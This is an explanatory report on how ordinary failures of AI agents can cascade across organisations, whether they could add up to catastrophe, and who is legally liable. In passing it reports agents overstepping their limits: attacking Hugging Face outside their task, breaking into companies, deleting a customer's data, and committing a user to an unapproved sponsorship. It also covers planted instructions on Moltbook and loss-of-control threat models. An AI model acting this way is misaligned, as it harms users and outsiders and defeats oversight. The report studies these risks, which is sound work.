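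Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with few accidents, such as US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that these organisations trained constantly, used overlapping checks and paid close attention to small errors. Perrow thought no organisation could fully combine the on-the-spot decisions that complexity requires with the central control that tight coupling requires. The carriers came close by switching between the two. Crews normally followed rank, but in a crisis authority passed to whoever knew most, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

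Perrow's defenders objected that these organisations had unusual advantages, including generous budgets and constant practice. A carrier can also wave off a plane and let it try again, so its work may not be as tightly coupled as it looks. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found enough near-accidents to favour Perrow, although no accidental nuclear explosion had occurred. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, however, criticised Perrow for never giving a clear way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes his theory hard to test.

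Knight's loss partly supports both views. A setting that revived code unused for nine years is the sort of interaction Perrow had in mind, and at 1,500 trades a second there was hardly any time to understand it. Yet a second check of the eight servers would have prevented the loss, and a high-reliability organisation would probably have read the emails. The inquiry's findings fit the Berkeley view better, but Perrow's view is more useful for deciding what to change when nobody can predict the next fault, because loosening the coupling helps with many kinds of fault. For example, a one-day hold on cancelled goods would protect the hospital against a misread unit, a mistyped order or a software bug.

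The Berkeley researchers mostly studied organisations with the authority to train their staff and stop the work. Failures that cross between companies are harder to handle because there may be no one with that authority.

### Three tiers of control

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers, according to the rules that all the interacting agents have in common.

| Tier | What one organisation can see | What it can stop |
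|---|---|---|
| Singular governance, where one organisation governs every agent | Everything it chooses to record | Any agent |
| Federated governance, where several organisations follow agreed rules | Its own agents and whatever the others have agreed to share | Its own agents, while a shared platform may be able to pause the rest |
| Open environments, where no central authority exists | Its own agents and the outward behaviour of others | Only its own agents |

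If a single health service owned the hospitals, the supplier and the depot in the example, it could compare the cancellation with the rush of orders, see that one had led to the other, and freeze both. The information would still be scattered among many agents, but one organisation would have the right to collect it.

If the hospitals and the supplier are separate but trade under an agreement, each keeps its own records. Each of the other hospitals sees only a slightly larger order of its own, which looks harmless, and the simultaneous rise could be detected only on the shared platform. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap. The agreement could require a unit beside every stock figure, a waiting period before a cancellation takes effect, and a circuit breaker that pauses trading when orders surge. Even then, two organisations may use the same word differently. For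 example, "available" might mean "on the shelf" to one and "not yet promised to anyone" to the other.

Mistakes are also harder to reverse once another organisation is involved. In an invented case from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. A manager could cancel the purchase if it were still internal to the company, but once another firm has accepted the deal, she has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

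In an open environment, there may be no marketplace to complain to. If unknown agents read the depot's figure from a public website, the supplier may not know whether twenty large orders come from twenty hospitals or from one buyer using twenty names. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. Other researchers recorded 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions there for agents to follow. The platform also had a flaw that let anyone edit existing posts, so a post that was safe when checked could become dangerous later.

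No single operator can stop a failure that spreads across such an environment. The flash crash is a mild example, because the five-second pause covered E-minis but not the individual shares that kept falling. Financial regulators could at least extend such pauses to other markets. Reid and colleagues find no body that has brought together the operators of agent platforms to arrange similar pauses, and note that an operator who halted everyone's agents might lack legal protection.

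An organisation only partly chooses its tier when it decides where to deploy its agents. A company may build an agent to deal with human customers, and some of those customers may later start sending agents of their own. The company's system has then moved out of the first tier, although the company changed nothing and may not have noticed.

### How much of the evidence is simulation

The evidence that language-model agents at different organisations can harm one another through ordinary dealings comes mostly from simulations. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark that Reid and colleagues cite, models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, they usually depleted it quickly, although they could have sustained it. Evidence of language models keeping prices high together or bargaining in bad faith also comes from experiments with invented markets. These studies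 show that such behaviour is possible, but a simulated fishery lacks regulators, contracts and managers who check the accounts.

The flash crash, Knight's losses and the German petrol prices are the best field evidence, but they came from older and much simpler programs than language-model agents. Those programs followed fixed rules or learned a narrow task. A language-model agent might instead notice that something is wrong and stop, or find a way round the control that was supposed to stop it.

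A few cases involve both real organisations and language models, including the planted instructions on Moltbook, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and the harmful package that Claude Mythos 5 published. All of these involved an attack of some kind. There is still no well-documented case like the hospital's, in which honest agents at several organisations turn one small error into a shortage.

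That may be partly because nobody is in a position to document one. Reid and colleagues report that public incident databases record harm only once it becomes public, and that companies worried about their reputations have little reason to share failures they find internally. In the hospital example, each of the other hospitals could have reported only a slightly larger order.

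## Could a series of ordinary failures end in catastrophe?

The shortage in the hospital example would probably end with the next few deliveries. A patient would have gone without treatment, but the depot would restock and the hospital could add the missing unit to its stock record. But some researchers think failures of this size could add up to a catastrophe if they weakened the systems people rely on to recover. Others expect most failures to stay small, and some think the greater danger is an AI system that causes harm deliberately.

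The answer depends largely on what counts as a catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a decline from which humanity can never recover. An event that killed thousands of people would fall far short of that, and showing that ordinary failures could cause such an event would take much less evidence.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

People who write about existential risk from AI usually imagine a sudden event. In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of risk decisive. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Her argument runs roughly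 as follows:

1. Many AI systems cause limited damage in different places, such as labour markets, elections and computer networks.
2. The damage spreads to whatever depends on those places.
3. Problems from different systems make one another worse. People who no longer trust the news, for example, are harder to reassure in a financial crisis.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption does more harm.
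5. Past some threshold, a modest shock is enough to cause a collapse.

Kasirzadeh compares a series of ordinary AI failures to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible. She also imagines a 2040 in which fake videos have ruined public debate, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. In this scenario, a cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments are too busy with their own crises to act together, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

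The story shows how the pieces could combine, but not how likely that is. Its trigger is also a coordinated attack rather than an ordinary failure. Kasirzadeh's definition would allow an accidental trigger, such as a faulty software update, but an accident is unlikely to hit three continents at once unless their grids share software.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can travel, but it is weak evidence for an irreversible collapse because most of the disrupted economies recovered. Another objection is that so many interacting effects are impossible to predict. She answers that this is a reason to monitor them and look for early warning signs. But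 she leaves open where the thresholds lie, and without knowing them it is hard to tell whether a society is coping or approaching collapse.

### Harm that continues whichever agent is replaced

If no single failure is decisive, correcting one agent may not help. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. For example, when a group is walking to a restaurant, it hardly matters who is in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up.

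Critch's main example of a harmful process is competition between companies. In one version, AI tools first replace managers, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. In a second, the tools replace engineers first. In a third, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. All three versions end with automated companies trading mainly with one another and using up water and farmland that people need. Critch concludes that making one company's AI safer would not be enough, because a less careful competitor would take its place. He would also reduce the competitive pressure.

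The hospitals' rush for vials works the same way on a small scale. If twenty agents are emptying a depot and a more cautious agent replaces one of them, the other nineteen can still empty it. No single agent is a but-for cause of the shortage, but a rule that rationed orders would protect the depot from all of them.

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. They first ask whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If none is, they call the problem "diffusion of responsibility". They place the flash crash of 2010 in this category because trading programs from many companies produced it together.

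In one hypothetical case, a free program predicts whether someone will be arrested, and employers use it to reject applicants. Some of those rejected can't find work and begin to steal. Police use the same program to choose suspects, and each arrest raises the person's predicted chance of being arrested again. No employer or police force intended this cycle, and each could point to a prediction that proved accurate. An investigator who examined a single rejection would find little wrong with it.

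### How dependence could make errors harder to correct

Societies have corrected many harmful processes, including some that began with nobody in charge. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken people's ability to correct such processes. In their account, economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people influence them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. In the US, wages and other payments for labour equal about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending equals about 70%.

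A government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to keep those workers healthy and educated. It also needs officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. They argue that many more states could end up in that position if AI systems did most of the work. People could still complain about a harmful policy, but a strike would achieve little if nobody needed their labor.

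Fixing a problem in one part of society can also create a weakness in another. If AI took most jobs, a government could support people with the money AI generated. That would make up for lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that none of this requires an AI system to seek power, because companies and governments already have reasons to replace people with cheaper machines.

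The claim that ordinary failures could end in catastrophe depends on a long series of steps, several of which are disputed. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, say that even human-level AI would not make it possible to run a bureaucracy without people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This assumption is a serious problem for predictions of collapse, because a society that could not keep its power grids running would struggle to run data centres. It is less of a problem for the prediction that people quietly lose influence in a prosperous economy, which Kulveit and colleagues also consider possible.

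### What would have to go wrong together

Ordinary failures accumulate when they arrive faster than people can repair them. Suppose a health service's technicians can fix ten software faults a week. If nine arrive each week, the backlog stays small, but if eleven arrive, it grows by about 50 a year, and the unrepaired faults may cause new ones. Greater dependence on AI agents could both increase failures, because there are more agents that can fail, and slow repairs, because fewer people know how to do the work without them.

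A long backlog is survivable if backups work, so the argument also depends on common causes that disable the backups along with the main systems. A hospital that replaced a failed ordering agent with another running on the same model might gain very little, because the replacement could fail in the same way.

The losses must also be permanent. Critch and Russell note that people were able to reverse the damage from the flash crash, but warn that this may not always be possible. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each plan to retaliate automatically if their warning systems detect an attack, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. In a version where people watch the screens, the war still happens because they have orders to retaliate. For a catastrophe to be existential, there must be no surviving group anywhere that could rebuild.

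Finally, the causes of the failures must be too unclear for people to learn from them in time. Anthropic had full transcripts and could experiment on the models, but it still took about six weeks to replace its first explanation of the Claude break-ins. If similar failures kept occurring during such a delay, engineers might repair the wrong thing, as Knight Capital's staff did when they removed the new code from seven working servers.

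Most of these conditions have appeared separately. Knight's system traded faster than its staff could find the fault, and in November 2026 many organisations were rushing to patch flaws in the programming language PHP at the same time. But nobody has documented a case in which all four conditions held at once across many organisations, and the full argument depends on their occurring together and persisting.

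### Why small incidents reveal little about the largest one

Past incidents, most of which have been minor, are a poor guide to the danger if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a loss falls only slowly as its size increases. A few events can then account for most of the total harm.

Suppose every incident with an agent causes a loss of at least 1 unit. If the agent's losses are light-tailed, the chance of exceeding a given loss halves with each additional unit. If they are heavy-tailed, the chance of a loss greater than x is 1/x.

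| Size of loss | Light-tailed agent | Heavy-tailed agent |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 | 50% | 50% |
| More than 10 | 0.2% | 10% |
| More than 100 | Practically never | 1% |
| More than 1,000 | Practically never | 0.1% |

Half of all incidents cause a loss of less than 2 units with either agent, so a typical week looks the same. Over ten incidents, the light-tailed agent has a 98% chance of causing no loss above 10 units, and the heavy-tailed agent has a 35% chance. Ten small incidents are therefore some evidence that a manager has the safer agent, but such a run is less than three times as likely with that agent as with the other.

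A longer record is more useful for estimating medium-sized losses than the largest ones. If none of 100 incidents caused a loss above 100 units, the manager can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of incidents would, but she still doesn't know whether one of those rare losses would be 200 units or 2 million. With the heavy-tailed agent, the next 100 incidents have roughly a one in eleven chance of including a loss at least ten times as large as the worst of the first 100.

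Cascades can cause very uneven losses even when they always stop. In the earlier model of an error spreading between agents, the average error reached 20 agents when each agent passed it to an average of 0.95 others. If the number each agent passes it to varies randomly as the model assumed, about 70% of errors reach five agents or fewer, and a few very large cascades raise the average. Someone who saw only the first few errors would probably think the system was safer than it was.

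Nobody has enough data to say whether losses from AI agents follow a heavy-tailed pattern. Real losses also have a ceiling, which the 1/x formula leaves out. An error in the hospital's ordering agent can harm only patients who depend on the hospital, the supplier or the depot. Past incidents may have been far below that ceiling, so finding it requires examining what the agent is connected to and what it has permission to do. Heavy tails are therefore a reason to distrust a reassuring record, but they don't show that a catastrophe is possible.

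### The case for resilience

Most known cascades stopped, usually for reasons that people can identify and reproduce. The E-mini began to recover after a five-second pause brought buyers back. Knight's losses fell mainly on Knight itself. The outages of November 2026 were inconvenient, but there was no sign that one had caused another. Many failures stop because they have no more connections to spread through, because they reach a limit, or because someone gets frustrated enough to switch the system off.

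People also change their systems after accidents. Replit's chief executive promised to separate test databases from live ones after the company's agent deleted a customer's data. Official guidance has also begun to cover failures among agents. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a chapter on societal resilience, and its companion report's principles include stability among multiple agents and the ability to interrupt them. But guidance alone is not enough. Knight's system failed again in 2012, even though the firm had already had a costly accident in 2011 and a federal rule on market access was in force.

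Physical and legal steps also slow agents down. An agent can cancel an order in a second, but a lorry takes hours to move the vials, and a new drug needs years of trials. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that where mistakes are dangerous, AI is adopted decades after it is invented, largely because of safety concerns. A reader who reviewed Critch's essay made a related objection to his stories, arguing that competition does not force everyone to adopt the fastest system, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may resist automation.

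This argument is weaker where adoption is already quick. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core operation of US critical infrastructure, and that organisations are adopting it faster than they can protect against the risks. Delays in developing new medicines would also do little to protect patients in the hypothetical hospital, where giving an existing agent permission to cancel orders was enough to endanger one.

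In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI highly important and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they are confident that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. Because they expect highly capable models to be widely available, they do not want safety to depend only on making each model behave well. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central.

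Resilience is the ability to keep essential services going during a failure and to restore the rest afterwards. For the hospitals, it could mean a week's spare stock and pharmacists who can order by phone, as well as the one-day hold on cancelled goods. Such measures can help even if nobody predicted the fault.

This position is closer to Kasirzadeh's than it may seem, because she also wants people to watch for weaknesses across many sectors, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. The main disagreement is about whether AI will weaken institutions faster than people can strengthen them. Kapoor and colleagues rely on institutions to give people time to adapt, while Kulveit and colleagues think institutions may stop serving people they no longer need. Spare stock and trained pharmacists would help with a shortage, but would not restore citizens' influence over a state that no longer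 needed their work.

### Would a misaligned AI be the greater danger?

Another reviewer of Critch's essay granted that some harmful processes have no single culprit, but thought the essay distracts from the biggest problems, which come from agents with goals of their own. A good argument for this view is that, unlike an accident, a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what people intend) might choose the worst moment, try again after it fails and interfere with repairs.

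In the earlier example, independent failures stopped all five hospitals' ordering systems together on only one day in ten billion. But an attacker with a 50% chance of disabling each system on a day of its choice would disable all five in about 3% of attempts. Backups that protect well against independent faults may therefore do little against an attacker.

Misalignment may also be an unstated assumption in the stories about competition. If every automated company did exactly what its owners wanted, the companies would stop before the water ran out, because the owners need clean water. Obedient agents could stop production as efficiently as they had run it. Critch's supporters can answer that each owner keeps the profits from one company but bears only a small share of the damage. Every agent could then obey its owner while the companies together did something none of the owners wanted. People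 have sometimes solved such problems with laws and treaties, and obedient agents might help them negotiate.

Experts disagree about how likely an AI system is to escape human control. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. The report distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's control, from a passive form, in which people rely too heavily on AI for important decisions. The passive form is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

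Accidents and deliberate harm by AI can also combine. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they knew the attack was outside their task, and ordinary security lapses gave them the opportunity. A misaligned AI could more easily harm a society with long repair backlogs and shared weaknesses, so people who fear deliberate action still have good reason to worry about accidents.

### What evidence would help decide

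Bengio and colleagues report that errors can spread and grow as agents pass work to one another, and that agents with the same underlying model or tools may fail together. They say evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited", but the risks may increase as more organisations use several agents at once. The incidents of the summer came later, but they mostly involved agents attacking systems, so they added little evidence about honest mistakes that spread.

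Several observations could help show whether ordinary failures are accumulating or people are keeping up with them.

| What to watch | Would favour accumulation | Would favour resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to repair a failure | It rises as organisations add agents | It stays level or falls |
| Backups | They often fail together with the main system | They usually take over |
| Faults that an inquiry has explained | They keep recurring at other organisations | They become rare |
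| Work during an outage | Staff can no longer do it without agents | Staff can keep essential services going |

The view that deliberate action matters more would gain support if severe incidents involved agents hiding what they were doing or resisting attempts to stop them, while honest mistakes caused only minor harm. A disaster in which every agent had followed its instructions would count against that view and support Critch's.

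Most of this evidence is hard to collect, but hospitals can gather the kind in the last row of the table without waiting for an accident. A hospital can switch off its ordering agent for a day and see whether its pharmacists can still get what they need. Twenty hospitals that share a depot would learn more by doing this on the same day, because their pharmacists would all be calling the same few people.

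## Who answers for the harm when nobody chose it?

The patient who went without her antibiotic cannot sue the ordering agent, which is not a legal person and owns nothing. To get compensation, she has to show that a person or organisation owes it to her, and everyone she might name can truthfully say they did not choose what happened.

### Many hands, a gap and a crumple zone

In a 1980 article about government officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it can be hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, where teams write programs and often build on other companies' code. She added that people accept bugs as inevitable and blame the computer for human mistakes, while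 software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible, a problem he called the responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could know and control what it would do. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes his claim that the maker or operator of a learning machine "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour". If so, it would be unfair to blame them, and it makes no sense to blame the machine.

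People tend to blame somebody anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person nearest the failure similarly protects the system and its makers. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but not Uber. The driver was at fault, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's weak oversight of its drivers. In the hospital case, the obvious candidate for a moral crumple zone is the pharmacist who took four days to notice the empty shelf.

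Critics of Matthias reply that there is no gap, because people chose to build the agent, sell it, and let it cancel orders without approval. If those people could not predict what it would do, they had a reason to restrict it. The law has long made owners pay when their dogs bite, even though nobody can predict whom a dog will bite. Mukherjee and Chang similarly want courts to focus on the human choices that shaped a system rather than on its autonomy.

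The reply works well against the idea that unpredictability excuses everyone, but less well if each choice was reasonable at the time. The vendor may have tested its agent carefully, and the manager may have followed the vendor's advice. Blaming either of them would then be unfair, but a court could still make one of them pay if the law allowed liability without fault.

### What a claimant has to prove

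Negligence law requires fault. According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was both the actual and the "proximate" cause of an injury. A cause is proximate, roughly, if the harm was foreseeable enough to hold the defendant responsible. The analysis gives the example of a company that skips tests of how its navigation software handles construction zones. A car using the software then speeds up at an unmarked road closure and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian has a good case because one company skipped specific tests, and road closures are common enough to make the harm foreseeable.

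The hospital's patient would have more trouble at every stage. The hospital clearly owes its patients a duty of care, but it is less clear that the supplier owes one to a patient it has never heard of. It is very doubtful that other hospitals owe her a duty not to order too much.

To prove a breach, she must show that somebody took less care than a reasonable person would have. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. This resembles the earlier calculation of whether the agent should check the stock. But the hospital can say that nobody had measured how often its new agent misread a record.

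Factual cause is hard to prove because she must link her injury to the careless act, not merely to the agent. Even if she proves that the hospital should have had a pharmacist approve every cancellation, she must still show that this check would probably have saved the delivery. If the pharmacists were no more alert than the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, the delivery would still have been lost about six times in seven, and her claim would fail even though the hospital had been careless. She would have a stronger claim about the stock system, because the word "vials" beside the number would very likely have prevented the misreading.

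If the supplier's agent had independently dropped the same delivery, the but-for test would clear both agents' owners. Courts can avoid that result, as California's do, by asking whether each owner's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

Finally, the patient must have suffered an injury that was foreseeable enough. A hospital can easily foresee that a wrongly cancelled order may leave it short of medicine. But its lawyers could argue that the lasting shortage came from the rush by other hospitals' agents, which nobody expected.

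### Is it enough that a type of failure was foreseeable?

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) argues that foreseeability is hard to apply to AI agents, because a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce and a user cannot predict the steps an agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. The legal scholar Anat Lior proposes that courts consider the general type of failure, since alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even if no one could foresee a particular one. Yao accepts that this approach can show that a developer owed some duty of care, but objects that it does not help a court divide fault among several parties.

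Both points seem right, and the result depends heavily on how specifically a court describes the failure. Anyone who has used a language model could foresee that it might misread a quantity, but nobody could have foreseen that this agent would mistake 40 vials for 40 boxes that morning and set off a rush in another region. Precedent supports Lior's approach, because courts do not usually require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how the harm came about. But the approach can go too far, since a description as broad as "an AI system might do something harmful" would make every injury foreseeable. A sensible description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, if the foreseeable failure is "the agent may confuse units", the hospital can guard against it by storing the unit with the number.

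Yao proposes using the interaction log to find where an agent departed from what its user had authorised. One example comes from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

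A court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of steps in the log connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated purpose and permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk line, for instance by doing something irreversible or affecting outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

The sponsorship served Heyneman's goal, but he had not approved it. Yao therefore compares the agent to an independent contractor who chooses his own methods, for which a client is generally not liable. Responsibility would fall on whoever built or deployed the agent without a spending limit, unless Heyneman had knowingly given it blanket authority to pay. If an agent pursues an aim unrelated to the user's goal, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", who has abandoned the job for his own purposes. The user would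 then not be liable, but the developer would be, for a defective design.

Unlike an AI agent, the human contractor or employee in these comparisons can be sued for what he did. The old doctrines explain why the user should not have to pay, but not why the developer should. That requires a separate argument about who can best prevent or absorb the loss.

The hospital's agent had permission to make the cancellation, which was connected to the goal of avoiding waste, but it affected outsiders and nobody confirmed it first. The manager had given the agent blanket authority, so Yao's approach would probably divide the fault between the hospital and the vendor. It offers less guidance on the supplier and the other hospitals, whose agents were pursuing their own goals.

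The log could be useful without explaining the misreading. The hospital's four entries contain nothing about boxes, but they show that the agent cancelled without asking anyone. A bigger problem is that the company most likely to be sued often controls the log. Yao proposes that courts treat missing or selective records as evidence against that company and, in some cases, require the company to prove that it was not responsible.

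### What the rules do about an unclear cause

Several older rules make it easier to win compensation, but they remove different obstacles.

| Rule | What the claimant no longer has to prove | What she still has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | That anybody was careless | That the product was defective and caused the harm |
| Vicarious liability | That the employer itself was careless | That an employee committed a wrong in the course of the job |
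| Joint and several liability | Which liable party should pay how much | That each party she sues is liable |
| Shifted burden of proof | The disputed fact, unless the defendant disproves it | The facts that trigger the shift |

Strict liability helps injured people when everyone acted reasonably. The usual justification, which a California judge gave in 1944, is that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. But strict liability does not help a patient who cannot show that the agent's error led to her injury.

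Vicarious liability makes an employer legally responsible for an employee's wrongs. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% put the employer over the 60% threshold at which it could be made to pay all the damages. A court could treat an AI agent like an employee, but it would first have to decide what counts as carelessness in a machine, perhaps by asking whether a human clerk who made the same mistake would have been careless.

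Joint and several liability lets a victim collect everything she is owed from any one liable party. Suppose she loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault, a rich company is 1% at fault, and a bankrupt one is 98% at fault. She can recover $99,000 from the rich company. If each company paid only for its own share, she would receive $1,000. The rule spares her from having to work out how much each company contributed to the harm when events are hard to untangle, but it is hard on a company that contributed very little.

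Shifting the burden of proof is the only approach that deals directly with cases where nobody can establish the cause. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction, and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. He could not tell whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the pellet was not his. A patient could be in a similar position if two agents each carelessly issued a cancellation and nobody could tell from the logs which one took effect.

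### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) combines strict liability, joint and several liability, and shifts in the burden of proof. It counts software as a product, and a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how a product may change as it learns and how connected products can be expected to affect it.

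Article 10 begins with the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then sets out these presumptions:

- **Defect:** The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it was required to disclose. It does the same if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.
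- **Causal link:** The court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the product is shown to be defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- **Excessive difficulty:** The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving them after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. She must also show that what she cannot prove is at least likely.

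The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. How much the last one helps claimants depends on the country. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, so requiring a claimant to show only that it is likely could make a large difference. The presumption may add little in Ireland, where a claimant already wins by showing that something is more likely than not.

Suppose the patient sues the company that sold the ordering agent. If she makes a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose the trace, and if it refuses, the court will presume that the agent was defective. An ordering agent that misreads stock typically causes shortages, so the court would probably presume the causal link as well. Under Article 13, the company could not reduce its liability to her by pointing out that the supplier's agent also contributed. It could later try to recover part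 of the money from any other company liable under the directive.

Earlier European rulings may also help her. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 case about pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could treat all of them as defective without proof that a particular one was faulty. This reasoning suits AI agents well, because re-running an agent can show how often it misreads a figure.

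A manufacturer can still escape liability under the directive if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. The vendor of the hospital's agent should not succeed with this defence just by arguing that nobody can predict what a language model will do, because a simple test with a number and no unit would have revealed the fault.

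The law also leaves out many victims. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. Heyneman's sponsorship bill would not qualify. The companies that the Claude models broke into could not have claimed for their losses either, even if the directive had been in force. A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so the law may not cover harm from some models still in testing.

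The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to bring their own laws into line. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 rules, so there may be disputes over which rules cover an agent that a company sold in November and updated in January. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that it passed the law that week. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) stated on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A claimant normally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company, so Austrian patients may have to use the older law for now.

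### The directive that the EU dropped

The product liability directive would not help the patient sue the hospital for using the agent carelessly, unless the hospital counted as its manufacturer. She would need national negligence law, where proving the cause is hardest. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such claims. Article 4, reproduced by EU Monitor, would have required courts to presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did or failed to do, subject to conditions. According to a European Parliament summary, the claimant would still have had to prove the fault. If the patient had shown that the hospital was careless about approvals, the hospital would have had to prove that its carelessness did not lead to the cancellation.

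In February 2025 the European Commission said it expected to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. The Commission approved the withdrawal that July and made it official in October with its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

The incidents of 2026 have revived the argument. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate that now includes harm done during testing, before a system goes on sale. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the act mainly sets duties for companies and enforcement rules for regulators, and does not give victims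 a way to claim damages. It could still help them indirectly, since breaking a mandatory safety requirement can create a presumption that the product is defective. Parliament and governments have delayed a core part of the act, so that help may also come late.

### California and the defence that the AI did it

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

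The bill's final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and claimants still have to prove their case. This is less strict than TechNet, an industry group, had predicted when it objected that the bill would create strict liability and remove arguments about foreseeability and user error.

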